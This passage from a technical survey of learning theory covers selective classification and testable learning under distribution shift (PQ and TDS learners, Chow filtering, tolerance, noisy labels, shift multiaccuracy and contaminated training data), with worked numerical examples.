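4. Otherwise find the smallest threshold τ for which the accepted test inputs in the region with |p(x)| > τ have at least R times the share that such inputs have in the sample from P, plus a small allowance for sampling error. Reject every input in the region with |p(x)| > τ and return to step 2.

A filter can detect a harmful shift using only constant polynomials. Let P be the standard normal distribution, and let f̂ predict 1 where x ≥ 2. This region has 2.3% of P's mass, and suppose it has half of Q's. With R = 10, ε = 10% and ℓ = 0, the constant 0.43 is a candidate for the region because its average under P, counting it as 0 outside the region, is just under 1%. The same average on the test data is 21.5%, so the filter makes a cut. The region's share of the test data is about 22 times its share of P, which is more than R, and the filter rejects all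 the test data there. The true rule might predict 0 everywhere, in which case f̂ would be wrong on 2.3% of P but on half of Q. The filter of Goel and colleagues can't detect a shift with a constant, since the square of a constant has the same average on any data.

The drawback is that the filter uses the training labels only through f̂. It would make the same cut even if every training example beyond 2 had label 1 and f̂ were almost certainly correct there.

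### Why the search is tractable

The average in step 2 is a linear function of p's coefficients, and the conditions on candidates define a convex set, so convex programming solves the search efficiently. Maximising the average of |p| instead would not be a convex problem. The search also doesn't require p to be nonnegative, which is hard to check for polynomials of degree 4 or more.

A suitable threshold always exists in step 4, by the same integration argument as for the filter based on squares. Here R times the average of |p| under P is at most about ε, but the filter reaches step 4 only when the test average exceeds ε.

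When the filter stops, every candidate averages at most ε on the accepted test data. The polynomials in the transfer lemma may be too large to be candidates, so the argument uses scaled-down copies. If p_up averages c under P over the region where f̂ predicts 0, then p_up multiplied by about ε/(Rc) is a candidate. This scaled copy averages at most ε on the accepted test data, so p_up averages at most about Rc there, as the lemma requires.

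The proof applies the filter's guarantee only to 1 − p_down and p_up, which the learner never needs to know. These polynomials depend on P, Q and C but not on the samples, so the guarantee only has to hold with high probability for one fixed pair. Goel and colleagues need their guarantee to hold for all polynomials at once, because their proof also involves the polynomial the learner fitted to the data. Unlike Chandrasekaran and colleagues, they also need a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. Both results assume that polynomials rarely take extreme values under P. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state this assumption as hypercontractivity and use it to bound the mean squares of p_up and 1 − p_down. Gaussians, log-concave distributions and independent bits satisfy hypercontractivity.

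Each cut rejects at least a certain fraction of the original test sample, which bounds the number of cuts regardless of sample size and keeps the selector from overfitting. But the bound is far too large to be practical. With the paper's constants, it exceeds 10¹⁵ cuts for d = 100, ℓ = 2 and limits of 10% on both error and rejection rate.

### Choosing R

The rejection rate on P is at most about 1/R, because each cut rejects at least R times as much of the test data as of P, and the rejected test shares add up to at most 1. (A sharper version of this bound, which shrinks with TV(P, Q), leads to a tolerant TDS learner.)

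A larger R therefore protects more of P from rejection but weakens the error guarantee. To meet a rejection limit of η, the learner sets R to about 1/η. With realizable labels, it then needs a training error of at most εη/2 to keep the test error below ε. At ε = η = 10%, R is 10 and the training error must be at most 0.5%, while at 1%, R is 100 and the limit is 0.005%.

The average gap between the sandwiching polynomials must be at most εη/8, which is 0.125% when both limits are 10%. For the decision tree with 100 leaves on 100 input bits, cutting the tree at depth 17 is enough, whereas the proof based on squares required depth 28. This reduces the number of coefficients from about 8 × 10²⁴ to about 8 × 10¹⁸, which is still far too many to compute.

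The filter also works with a classifier from any other source, and the transfer lemma bounds that classifier's error on accepted test inputs in terms of its training error. A user who already has a classifier therefore needs only unlabelled inputs from P and Q to build a selector for it. Unlike the selector produced by the filter based on squares, this selector is specific to the classifier.

### Running times

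The table compares PQ learners for realizable labels when ε and η are constants. A polynomial threshold function predicts 1 where some polynomial is at least 0, and its degree is the degree of that polynomial.

| Class | P | Earlier running time | With Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | d^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |
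| Threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform bits | 2^O(d) | Polynomial in d |
| Threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | Polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | None | Polynomial in d |

For DNF formulas and uniform inputs, PQ learning now takes about as long as PAC learning with the quasipolynomial algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan. The improvement matters only when there are many input bits, because every function of d bits is a polynomial of degree at most d. For a formula of size s = 1,000,000, (log₂ s)² is about 400, so a degree bound of that order is no improvement for inputs with 100 bits.

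For circuits, the exponent grows only like log(1/(εη)) as the limits on error and rejection shrink, but it grows much faster for the other classes in the table. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson proved in *Bounded Independence Fools Degree-2 Threshold Functions* (2010) that independence of order 1/γ⁹, up to logarithmic factors, fools these threshold functions to within γ. With γ proportional to εη, the exponent for uniform bits is about 1/(εη)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ when both limits are 10%. If we ignore constants and logarithms, d raised to that power is smaller than 2ᵈ only when d exceeds about 6.6 × 10¹⁹. Under a Gaussian, the exponent for threshold functions of degree 3 is of order (εη)^(−4116). For functions of several halfspaces under a log-concave P, the exponent is exponential in 1/(εη)⁴. The result is still the first of its kind for that class, since the known sandwiching polynomials for it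 lack the kind of coefficient bound that the earlier filter requires.

For single halfspaces with noisy labels, the exponent remains about 1/(εη)², or 1/ε⁴ when η = ε, because the known L1 and L2 degrees are similar. In the realizable case under a Gaussian, the special algorithm of Goel and colleagues is still much faster, running in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

### Whether sandwiching is necessary

Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials. It does not for realizable halfspaces, because the special algorithm avoids the degree of order 1/ε² that any sandwiching polynomials for halfspaces must have. In 2024 they also found a TDS learner for balanced intersections of halfspaces that relies on geometry instead of sandwiching, but no one has yet extended it to PQ learning.

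The evidence is less clear with noisy labels. Stavropoulos notes that all known algorithms for agnostic TDS learning with a fixed P rely on sandwiching. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, these algorithms take time d^Õ(1/ε²), while Stavropoulos's lower bound for statistical-query algorithms is d^Ω(1/ε). The lower bound assumes a stricter error requirement, which the sandwiching method also meets. So a method without sandwiching could still reduce the exponent from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε.

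## How much shift can be tolerated before the whole test set is rejected

The original definition of TDS learning requires the learner to accept only when P equals Q exactly, which almost never happens with real data. A learner could therefore satisfy it and still refuse every test set it meets in practice. Goel and colleagues closed this loophole by adding a tolerance θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a tolerant TDS learner with error γ must satisfy two requirements:

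- Soundness: if it accepts, then Q(h ≠ y) ≤ γ, where y is the true label.
- Completeness: if TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, it accepts.

Every TDS learner already tolerates a little shift. If it looks at m test inputs, replacing P with Q changes its probability of accepting by at most m·TV(P, Q). With 10,000 test inputs and a total variation distance of one in a million, that is at most one percentage point. At a distance of one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, and a test that compares moments can reject such data.

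Requiring a low error also limits how much shift the learner can tolerate. Let P be a standard Gaussian, and let Q be the same except that a fraction θ of its mass sits at a single point 50 standard deviations out. The distance between P and Q is θ, so the learner has to accept. All its training examples have label 0, which is consistent with a halfspace that labels the distant point 0 and with another that labels it 1. Whatever the learner predicts at that point, it has an error of θ under one of these two halfspaces. So for halfspaces, a user who wants an error below 5% can't ask for a tolerance above 5%.

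### Tolerance from a PQ learner

The conversion from PQ learning to TDS learning becomes tolerant if we raise the threshold for refusing from η to η + θ, where η is the PQ learner's rejection rate on P. The TDS learner then refuses only if the share of fresh test inputs that the selector s rejects exceeds η + θ by more than a small margin.

If TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, the selector s rejects at most η + θ of Q, so the learner accepts the test set. Whenever the learner accepts, its total error is at most γ + η + θ + ε. This bound adds the share of Q that s rejects to the PQ error γ, and ε covers the margin and the sampling error.

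For example, let γ, η and ε all be 1% and θ be 5%. The learner refuses if s rejects more than 6.5% of the fresh inputs. About 74,000 fresh inputs are enough to estimate the rejection rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. If Q is within 5% of P, the true rejection rate is at most 6%, and the estimate is at most 6.5%, so the learner does not refuse. If the learner accepts, the true rejection rate is at most 7% and the total error is at most 8%.

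The tolerance appears only in the final comparison, so it has no effect on the running time. For realizable halfspaces under a Gaussian P, a tolerant TDS learner takes time d^O(log(1/ε)), the same as a learner without tolerance. The user could also drop the fixed limit and use the estimate to bound the error. If s rejects 2% of the fresh inputs in the example, the error is at most 1% + 2.5% = 3.5%.

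### Using the filter directly when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, this route leads to too large an error. The PQ learner of Goel and colleagues has an error of order λ/η, so the total is of order λ/η + η + θ. Even if the hidden constant were 1, with a joint error λ of 1% the best choice of η would be 10%, and the total would be 20% plus θ. A better PQ learner would not help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that error and rejection rate cannot both fall below the order of √λ in general. TDS learners without tolerance achieve an error of order λ.

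The loss comes from requiring a PQ learner to keep its rejection rate on P low for every Q, even one that doesn't overlap with P. A TDS learner can reject the whole test set for such a Q, and has to avoid rejection only when Q is close to P. It can therefore run the filter based on squared polynomials at α = 1, where squares on the accepted test data may be 200 times as large as under P, instead of 400/η times.

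Goel and colleagues therefore use the filter without going through a PQ learner:

1. Run the filter on the test data with α = 1 and a small accuracy parameter.
2. Refuse the test set if the filter's selector rejects more than slightly over 2θ of it.
3. Otherwise fit a polynomial to the training labels by least squares, threshold it, and use the resulting classifier on every test input.

If TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, the selector rejects at most about θ of P and therefore at most about 2θ of Q, so the learner accepts the test set. The error is at most O(λ) + 2θ + ε, because the rejected inputs contribute at most 2θ and the argument with sandwiching polynomials bounds the remaining error by O(λ) + ε.

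The 2 in 2θ comes from rounding, since the sharper bound of about TV(P, Q)/9 on the filter's rejections from P would allow a limit of about 1.11θ. The constant in O(λ) matters more. With the factor of 200, the earlier calculation gives about 6,400λ, which is useless unless λ is below about 0.016%. The moment test, which has no tolerance, gives 32λ in the same running time, up to constants in the exponent.

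### Large shifts that the learner still accepts

The same learner also accepts some test distributions far outside its tolerance. Suppose P is uniform over bit strings that describe patients, with one bit for a patient's sex, and the test set contains only women. The total variation distance is 1/2, and a moment test rejects the test set because the average of that bit is 1 instead of 1/2. But the density of the test distribution Q is never more than twice that of P, so moving from P to Q can at most double a classifier's error.

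Goel and colleagues show that, with high probability, their learner accepts any Q with this property, because the filter removes almost nothing from it. At α = 1, the argument appears to work for density ratios up to just under ten.

The filter also tolerates mixtures of the two kinds of shift. If Q is within θ of a distribution whose density is at most twice that of P, the constants in the proof imply that the filter rejects at most about 1.25θ of Q, which is below the limit of 2θ. In the example, the test set could be women's records with a fraction θ replaced by arbitrary strings.

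### Balancing noise against shift

In an appendix to their paper on Chow filtering, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give sharper bounds that need only L1 sandwiching polynomials. Their learner trains a classifier, runs the Chow filter with some factor R > 1, and rejects the whole test set if the selector rejects clearly more than a fraction Rθ/(R − 1) of its points.

This limit follows from two inequalities. Each cut removes at least R times as much of the test data as of P, so P(s = 0) ≤ Q(s = 0)/R. If the distance is at most θ, then also Q(s = 0) ≤ P(s = 0) + θ. Combining them gives Q(s = 0) ≤ Rθ/(R − 1), apart from sampling error. With the transfer lemma for the accepted inputs, the total error is at most

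λ_test + R·(λ_train + opt_train) + Rθ/(R − 1) + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of the joint error and opt_train is the lowest training error of any classifier in C. A larger R magnifies the label noise, and a smaller R magnifies the shift. The table shows the effect when λ_train, λ_test and opt_train are each 1% and θ is 2%, leaving out ε.

| R | Noise term | Shift term | Total error, at most |
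|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 22% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 40% | 2.1% | 43.1% |

Going through the PQ learner from the same paper would give about 31% with the best possible η.

The learner can't compute the best R, because it depends on λ_train. But opt_train is never larger than λ_train, so R = 2 always gives an error of at most 4λ + 2θ + ε, where the coefficient of λ is 4 instead of 6,400. With realizable labels the noise term vanishes, and a large R brings the error down to about θ + ε. This is nearly the best possible for halfspaces, by the example with the distant point. A larger R requires a closer fit between the sandwiching polynomials, whose average gap must be at most ε/(16R).

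At the other extreme, Chandrasekaran and colleagues choose R just above 1 and get the bound λ + opt_train + 4√θ + ε. This bound has the best dependence on the noise, but it is useful only for tiny shifts, because the 4√θ term adds 4 percentage points at θ = 0.01% and 40 at θ = 1%.

As long as R stays bounded, the exponent in the running time depends only on ε, not on the product εη. For degree-2 threshold functions on uniform bits, the exponent is about 1/ε⁹, the same as for the 2024 TDS learner without tolerance.

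### Why the learner does not have to measure the distance

A more obvious design would estimate TV(P, Q) and reject the test set when the distance is too large. Deciding from samples whether two distributions are close or clearly far apart is called tolerant distribution testing. According to Goel and colleagues, all existing algorithms for this problem need time and data exponential in d when the inputs are d-dimensional.

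The TDS learner doesn't need as many samples as a distribution tester because it may accept even when Q is far from P, provided its classifier is accurate on Q. Let P be uniform over strings of 100 bits, and let Q be uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. A distribution tester has to report a distance of 1/2, but it can hardly tell the two apart until it sees some string twice, which takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples. The TDS learner accepts the data without detecting the difference, which does no harm because the density of Q is at most twice that of P.

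Whether this solution works depends on the function class. If Q is uniform over a much smaller random set of strings, low-degree polynomials still have nearly the same averages under P and Q, so decision trees of moderate size remain accurate. For monotone functions, a Q of this kind rules out any efficient TDS learner, even a non-tolerant one.

### Testing an assumption when nothing has shifted

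The same techniques apply to testable agnostic learning, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's 2023 model without distribution shift. Fast agnostic learners for halfspaces assume that the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. If they don't, the learner may output a poor classifier, and held-out data won't show whether this has happened. A measured error of 30% could mean that the labels are very noisy, or that the assumption failed and the learner missed a halfspace with an error of 5%. A testable learner guards against this by refusing to output a classifier unless its error is at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any classifier in C.

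The original definition guarantees acceptance only when the inputs follow the assumed distribution P exactly, a weakness it shares with the definition of TDS learning. Before 2024, all known algorithms relied at least partly on comparing moments and could reject data very close to P. Goel and colleagues gave the first tolerant algorithms, which accept whenever the input distribution is within θ of P and have error at most opt + 2θ + ε.

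Their algorithm filters the inputs with α = 1, refuses if it has to remove more than about 2θ of them, and runs L1 regression on the rest. If the sandwiching polynomials have an average squared gap of order ε² under P, the average squared gap on the accepted inputs is at most a constant factor larger, so the average gap is of order ε. Every classifier in C is then close to some low-degree polynomial on these inputs, which is enough for L1 regression to come within order ε of the best. The coefficient of opt is exactly 1, whereas λ had a large constant in the TDS bound, because the regression here uses labels from the same data used to judge the classifier. This requires a smaller gap between the polynomials, which raises the exponent for halfspaces from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε⁴.

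*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) improved the error bound to opt + θ + ε. Its filter, a forerunner of the Chow filter, compares averages of polynomials over the whole input space, without splitting it by a classifier's predictions. The algorithm sets R to 4θ/ε + 2 and refuses if the filter removes more than θ + ε/2 of the data. For θ = 5% and ε = 1%, R is 22 and the limit is 5.5%. The error is then at most opt + 6%, compared with opt + 11% for the 2024 algorithm.

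The new method needs only L1 sandwiching polynomials and no bound on their coefficients, so it covers arbitrary functions of k halfspaces when P is any fixed log-concave distribution. Even for a single halfspace and no tolerance for shift, earlier work under log-concave distributions either had a larger error or required tails that fall faster than exponentially. The running time is polynomial in d for fixed k and ε, but the exponent is exponential in 1/ε⁸. At ε = 10%, ignoring all other factors, the exponent has about 43 million digits.

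### Accepting a family of distributions

All these guarantees are centred on one distribution P, and total variation distance is a strict measure of departure from it. Let P be a standard Gaussian and Q a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.1 in every direction. The distance between them is about 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 0.97 in 1,000. This change does not matter for halfspaces through the origin, because moving a point directly away from the origin never changes its label. If the test inputs are instead Gaussian values rounded to two decimals, the distance from P is 1, the maximum, because P gives probability 0 to the set of rounded values. A filter based on polynomials would probably accept such data, but the tolerance θ does not guarantee it.

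Goel and colleagues leave open whether a learner can accept whenever Q is close to any member of a broad family of well-behaved distributions. This is possible in some cases if the learner only has to accept when Q is itself in the family. The 2023 learner for halfspaces through the origin can accept every isotropic log-concave Q, and some testable learners for halfspaces accept a whole family of distributions but have a larger error. In 2025, Klivans and colleagues still listed the problem as open for their own filter, because the filter needs samples from the specific distribution it compares the data with.

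Some of the faster special-purpose learners also have no tolerant version. In 2024, Goel and colleagues expected their techniques to extend to the improved TDS algorithms for intersections of halfspaces. In 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted that several TDS results for special classes still had no tolerant version.

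## What can be guaranteed when labels are noisy or the labelling rule changes

Abstaining protects a learner from unfamiliar inputs, but not from familiar inputs whose labels have changed. Suppose a platform tightens its rules on explicit pictures, so that 5% of the pictures its users post newly count as explicit. Users keep posting the same kinds of picture, so P equals Q and the unlabelled test data look the same as they would under the old rules. A TDS learner has to accept these data, and a PQ learner can reject only a few of the pictures. A learner trained on the old labels will therefore be wrong on about 5% of the test set.

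Goldwasser and colleagues mostly assume that the labelling rule stays the same. They consider this realistic for illegal images, because US law defines them by their content alone. But they note that a change in the law would break the assumption. Without this assumption, guarantees have to depend on the joint error λ.

### Why λ is unknown and unavoidable

Suppose C contains both the old rule and the new one. On each affected picture, any classifier disagrees with one of the two rules. Since P equals Q, the classifier's training error and test error add up to at least 5%, so λ, the smallest such sum for any classifier in C, is 5%. If the platform had kept the old rule, λ would be 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot estimate λ without test labels.

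The same pair of cases shows that no learner can guarantee an error clearly below λ. A learner that guarantees an error of at most ε whenever λ is 0 must output a classifier within ε of the old rule, because the labelling rule may not have changed. If it has changed, that classifier is wrong on at least λ − ε = 5% − ε of the test inputs. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2023 that no TDS learner can guarantee an error below order λ.

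A modest number of test labels would let the user measure the error directly, but they may be impossible to get. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of message platforms, where the training data may be public while the test data include private messages that nobody is allowed to label. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting the training data to resemble the test data can reduce the discrepancy but increase λ by any amount, and the learner would not detect the increase.

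### Why rejecting single points costs a square root

A PQ learner can do much worse than λ. Goldwasser and colleagues construct an example in which each classifier in C predicts 1 on a single integer and 0 on all others. For λ = 1%, P puts 1% of its weight on each of the integers from 1 to 10 and the other 90% on 11, and every training label is 0. Q is uniform over those ten integers, and its labels follow a classifier f that predicts 1 on one of them, chosen at random. Then f is wrong on 1% of P and on none of Q.

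No amount of data reveals which integer is special. For each of the ten, the learner has three options:

- Rejecting it adds 1% to the rejection rate on P.
- Predicting 0 is wrong with probability 1/10 and then affects 10% of Q, so it adds 1% to the expected error.
- Predicting 1 is wrong with probability 9/10, so it adds 9% to the expected error.

Every combination of these choices gives an expected sum of error and rejection rate of at least 10%, which is ten times λ. In general, using 1/√λ integers, each with weight λ, gives a sum of √λ. The theorem's bound is √λ/2 because 1/√λ may not be a whole number.

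A different number of integers gives the trade-off for any rejection rate η. With 2η/λ integers, the learner can reject at most half of them, so with probability at least 1/2 it accepts the special one. Predicting 0 there is wrong on λ/(2η) of Q, and guessing 1 on some integer does not help, because a wrong guess costs at least as much. So the error of order λ/η that the filtering algorithms achieve is the best possible order. For λ = 1%, leaving out constants, the trade-off is as follows:

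| Rejection rate η | Error λ/η |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |

The sum is smallest at η = √λ. To bring both rates down to 1%, λ would have to be about 0.01%.

Rejectron achieves the same square root with a smaller weight w. With the usual w = n + 1, a classifier that disagrees with h on one training point cannot be chosen. This is too strict when labels are noisy, because h fits some of the noise and the best classifier f may then disagree with h. If f is wrong on a fraction ν of the training points, it disagrees with h on at most 2ν of them. When the algorithm stops, the accepted points on which h and f disagree therefore make up at most 2wν + ε of the test points. Each cut removes a share of the test points at least w times the share of training points it removes, so Rejectron rejects at most 1/w of the training points. For ν = 1% and w = 7, both limits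 are about 14%, ignoring ε.

The theorem for fresh inputs has larger constants. At ν = 1%, it allows an error of 28% and a rejection rate of 57%, even with unlimited data and perfect test labels. The learner must also know ν in advance to choose w, which ordinary agnostic learning does not require.

### Random noise is less harmful

The square root disappears if the labels are wrong only at random. In the Massart noise model, a true rule f in C determines the correct labels, and each input receives the wrong label with its own probability, which is at most some ν below 1/2. A classifier's error is how often it disagrees with f. The construction with ten integers does not fit this model, because the special integer always has the wrong label in the training data. Under Massart noise, each input's correct label is the more likely one, so it can be identified with enough data.

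Goldwasser and colleagues run ERM on an additional labelled sample and use the resulting classifier to relabel the original n training points. With high probability all the new labels are correct, so Rejectron can run as if there were no noise. Its error and rejection rate again fall like the square root of d/n, where d is the VC dimension. But the additional sample must be of order dn²/(δ²(1 − 2ν)²). For d = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a noise rate ν of 10%, this is about 125 billion examples, ignoring constants.

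### Noise in the training labels and in the test labels

In the construction with ten integers, f makes all its errors on the training data, and Q gives ten times as much weight as P to the input where f errs. Errors that f makes on Q already count at their full weight there, so a shift cannot magnify them further. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this in their 2026 definition of PQ learning with noisy labels. With λ split as before into λ_train and λ_test, they require

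Q(h ≠ y and s = 1) ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + ε,

where opt_train is again the lowest training error in C. Their Chow filter meets this requirement. At η = 10%, a joint error of 2% limits the error to 2% + ε if it comes entirely from the test labels, but only to 40% + ε if it comes entirely from the training labels and opt_train is also 2%. In the construction with ten integers, opt_train is 0 and the limit is 10% + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that their bound is tight for this construction, but they leave open whether even an inefficient algorithm could improve on it in other cases.

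The bound also covers some changes in the labelling rule. Suppose the platform's new rule changes the labels of pictures that make up 1% of P and 20% of Q. The new rule is wrong on 1% of the training data and on none of the test data, so λ is at most 1%. If the old rule fits the training labels perfectly, the error limit at η = 10% is 10% + ε. A learner that applies the old rule would be wrong on 20% of Q, so it must reject at least about half of the affected pictures. It can do this because they are much more common in Q than in P. When they are equally common in both, as in the opening example, the learner has no basis for rejecting them.

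### Three times the optimal error

A TDS learner avoids the square root because it can refuse a test set that consists only of rare training inputs. The standard guarantee, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieved in 2024, is a test error of at most λ + opt_train + ε. This guarantee is weak when P equals Q and the labels also follow the same distribution. Every classifier then has equal training and test errors, so λ is twice the optimal error opt and the guarantee becomes 3·opt + ε, while an ordinary agnostic learner achieves opt + ε. If the best classifier is wrong on 10% of the data, the two bounds are 30% + ε and 10% + ε.

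Because of this factor of three, known hardness results for agnostic learning do not carry over to TDS learning. Many of these results are for the statistical-query model, in which an algorithm receives only approximate averages. In TDS learning, these averages are over labelled training examples or unlabelled test inputs.

For halfspaces in d dimensions under a Gaussian P, a statistical-query algorithm needs time d^Ω(1/ε²) to reach error opt + ε. But Daniely showed in 2015 that, for any constant c > 1, an algorithm can reach c·opt + ε in polynomial time. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a fast TDS learner that may err three times as often as the best classifier.

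### Shift multiaccuracy

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter requirement that removes the term opt_train. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h, written SM(h) here, is the largest value of

Q(h ≠ f) − P(f ≠ y)

over all f in C. It is small if no classifier in C disagrees with h on the test inputs much more often than it errs on the training data. The classifier h may be randomised, in which case Q(h ≠ f) also averages over its random choices. The definition involves labelled training data and unlabelled test data, but no test labels.

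If Q is replaced by P, the same expression gives the multiaccuracy error MA(h), a notion from complexity theory and research on algorithmic fairness. Let disc(h) be the localized discrepancy, the largest value of Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f) over all f in C. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the test error:

1. SM(h) ≤ MA(h) + disc(h). For any f in C, Q(h ≠ f) is at most P(h ≠ f) + disc(h), and P(h ≠ f) is at most P(f ≠ y) + MA(h).
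2. Q(h ≠ y) ≤ λ + SM(h). Let g be the classifier that achieves λ. As in the classical bound, Q(h ≠ y) ≤ Q(g ≠ y) + Q(h ≠ g). The last term is at most P(g ≠ y) + SM(h), and the two errors of g add up to λ.

Together they give

Q(h ≠ y) ≤ λ + MA(h) + disc(h).

The classical bound uses the training error of h instead of MA(h). With noisy labels, every h in C has training error at least opt_train, but a randomised classifier can make MA(h) almost zero by imitating the noise.

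For example, let C contain only "always 0" and "always 1", and let 30% of the training labels be 1, independently of the input. ERM chooses "always 0". A randomised classifier can instead predict 1 with probability 30%, which gives a multiaccuracy error of 0. Suppose P equals Q, so the discrepancy is 0. The table compares the two classifiers under three kinds of test labels:

| Test labels | λ | Error of "always 0" | Error of the randomised classifier |
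|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| All 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% are 1, as in training | 60% | 30% | 42% |

The error rate of "always 0" can exceed λ by 30 percentage points, which is exactly opt_train, while the randomised classifier's error rate never exceeds λ. But if the labels have not changed, "always 0" makes fewer errors. Shift multiaccuracy protects against the worst possible test labels, so a user who is confident the labels have stayed the same may prefer ordinary training.

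Stavropoulos also proved that SM(h) is exactly the largest amount by which the test error of h can exceed λ, over all possible test labels. To see that the excess can be this large, suppose the test labels follow some f in C. Then the test error of h is Q(h ≠ f), and λ is at most P(f ≠ y).

### What the stricter definition requires

Under the new definition of agnostic TDS learning, a learner that accepts must ensure SM(h) ≤ ε, and it must still accept whenever P equals Q. Existing methods can be adapted to meet this definition. The learner starts with a rough estimate of the probability that each input has label 1. It then repeatedly uses an agnostic learner to find a classifier that correlates with the remaining errors, and uses that classifier to adjust the estimate. Each adjustment reduces the squared error, so on the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough to make MA(h) small. The 2024 test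 based on Chow parameters then checks that the discrepancy is also small.

When nothing has shifted, the new guarantee bounds the error of h only by 2·opt + ε, so h need not be a good agnostic learner. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a multiaccurate predictor that performs poorly. The inputs are uniformly random bit strings, each string's label is its last bit, and the classifiers in C depend only on how many bits are 1. A predictor that copies the first bit has a multiaccuracy error of 0, because every classifier in C is equally correlated with the first bit and the last. But it is right only half the time, while a majority vote over the bits does slightly better.

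Casacuberta and colleagues constructed an agnostic learner by calling a multiaccuracy algorithm repeatedly. They group the inputs by a weighted average of the earlier predictors and use the algorithm to find a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each group. Averaging keeps what the classifiers in C can detect and cancels much of the rest. To get within ε of the optimal error, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ calls, each with an accuracy of order ε². It changes only the labels between calls, not the input distribution, so it also works with a TDS learner designed for one particular P.

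Agnostic learning therefore reduces to the new form of TDS learning, provided that flipping all the labels of a classifier in C always gives another classifier in C. A TDS learner with accuracy ε yields an agnostic learner with error opt + O(√ε). The agnostic lower bound for halfspaces under a Gaussian has exponent 1/ε², so substituting √ε for ε shows that TDS learning them takes time d^Ω(1/ε) in the statistical-query model. This bound holds when d exceeds some large power of 1/ε. The best known algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²). At ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the optimal exponent lies between 100 and 10,000.

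### How many examples the learner needs

The number of examples depends on the Rademacher complexity of C under P, which measures how well classifiers in C can fit random labels. Suppose m inputs are drawn from P and each is given a random label of +1 or −1. A classifier's score is the absolute value of the average product of its predictions, also written as +1 or −1, and these labels. The Rademacher complexity at sample size m is the expected value of the largest score in C. It is 1 if C can fit every labelling of the sample, and close to 0 if no classifier does much better than chance.

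Stavropoulos proved that if this complexity is at most ε, then m · poly(1/ε) examples are enough for TDS learning with an accuracy of order ε. If it is above a constant times ε, the learner needs at least on the order of √m examples. The lower bound holds when C contains the classifier "always 1" and m is at least of order 1/ε².

The proof of the lower bound gives the TDS learner training data in which every input is labelled 1. If the learner accepts, comparing h with "always 1" shows that h predicts 1 on all but ε of Q. Comparing h with every other f in C, and with f's opposite, shows that f has nearly the same average under P and Q. The learner has therefore tested whether any classifier in C can distinguish the two distributions. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto had already shown in 2026 that Rademacher complexity determines how many samples such a test needs. Since the training labels contain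 no noise, the lower bound also applies to realizable training labels.

For example, let P be uniform over d-bit strings, and let C contain all monotone functions and their opposites. Two strings are comparable if one has a 1 wherever the other does, which happens for two random strings with probability at most 2·(3/4)ᵈ. A sample of somewhat fewer than 2^(0.2d) strings therefore probably contains no comparable pair, so a monotone function can fit any labels on it. The Rademacher complexity is still close to 1 at that size, so the learner needs at least about 2^(0.1d) examples.

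## The same filters on contaminated training data

The filters also work when an adversary corrupts the training data and the learner must classify clean inputs from P. The learner uses the filter to discard suspicious training examples before it fits a classifier, and it labels every test input.

In the bounded contamination model, also called nasty noise, the sample starts as n inputs from P, labelled by some f in C. An adversary sees all n examples and replaces at most a fraction ν of them, choosing both the new inputs and their labels. The learner receives the modified sample, usually with a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs from P. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with f on an input drawn from P. Labels are +1 and −1 in this section.

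### Why twice the contamination rate is a barrier

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002 and proved that no learner with a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2ν in general. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes their construction, in which two rules differ on a single input that has probability 2ν under P. With ν = 5% and 10,000 examples, about 1,000 examples are copies of that input, and the adversary relabels half of them. The data then look the same whichever rule is true. A deterministic classifier must choose one label for the input, so it is wrong on 10% of P under one of the two rules.

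ERM reaches this limit. The true rule errs on at most 500 of the 10,000 contaminated examples, so ERM's classifier also errs on at most 500. It may also be wrong on the 500 clean examples that the adversary removed, for a total of at most 1,000 errors on the original sample.

But ERM is NP-hard for halfspaces, and when P is arbitrary, learning them appears intractable even if only the labels are corrupted. The efficient algorithms below therefore assume a well-behaved P, such as a Gaussian.

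### Powers of the noise rate

Diakonikolas and colleagues built their 2017 filter for this problem. They estimated the Chow parameters of the true rule, then looked for a classifier with nearly the same parameters. For a single halfspace under a Gaussian, this gives an error of order ν·√log(1/ν). To remove the logarithm, they kept mainly examples near the estimated boundary, where a small error in its position is easier to detect, and repeated this with progressively thinner strips. The final error is of order ν, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

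For threshold functions of degree k, the error is about ν^(1/(k+1)). At ν = 1%, this is 22% for k = 2 and 40% for k = 4, ignoring constants. A better filter would not help much, because two such functions can disagree on a large part of P even when their Chow parameters are almost equal. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a method based only on these parameters can't do substantially better for large k.

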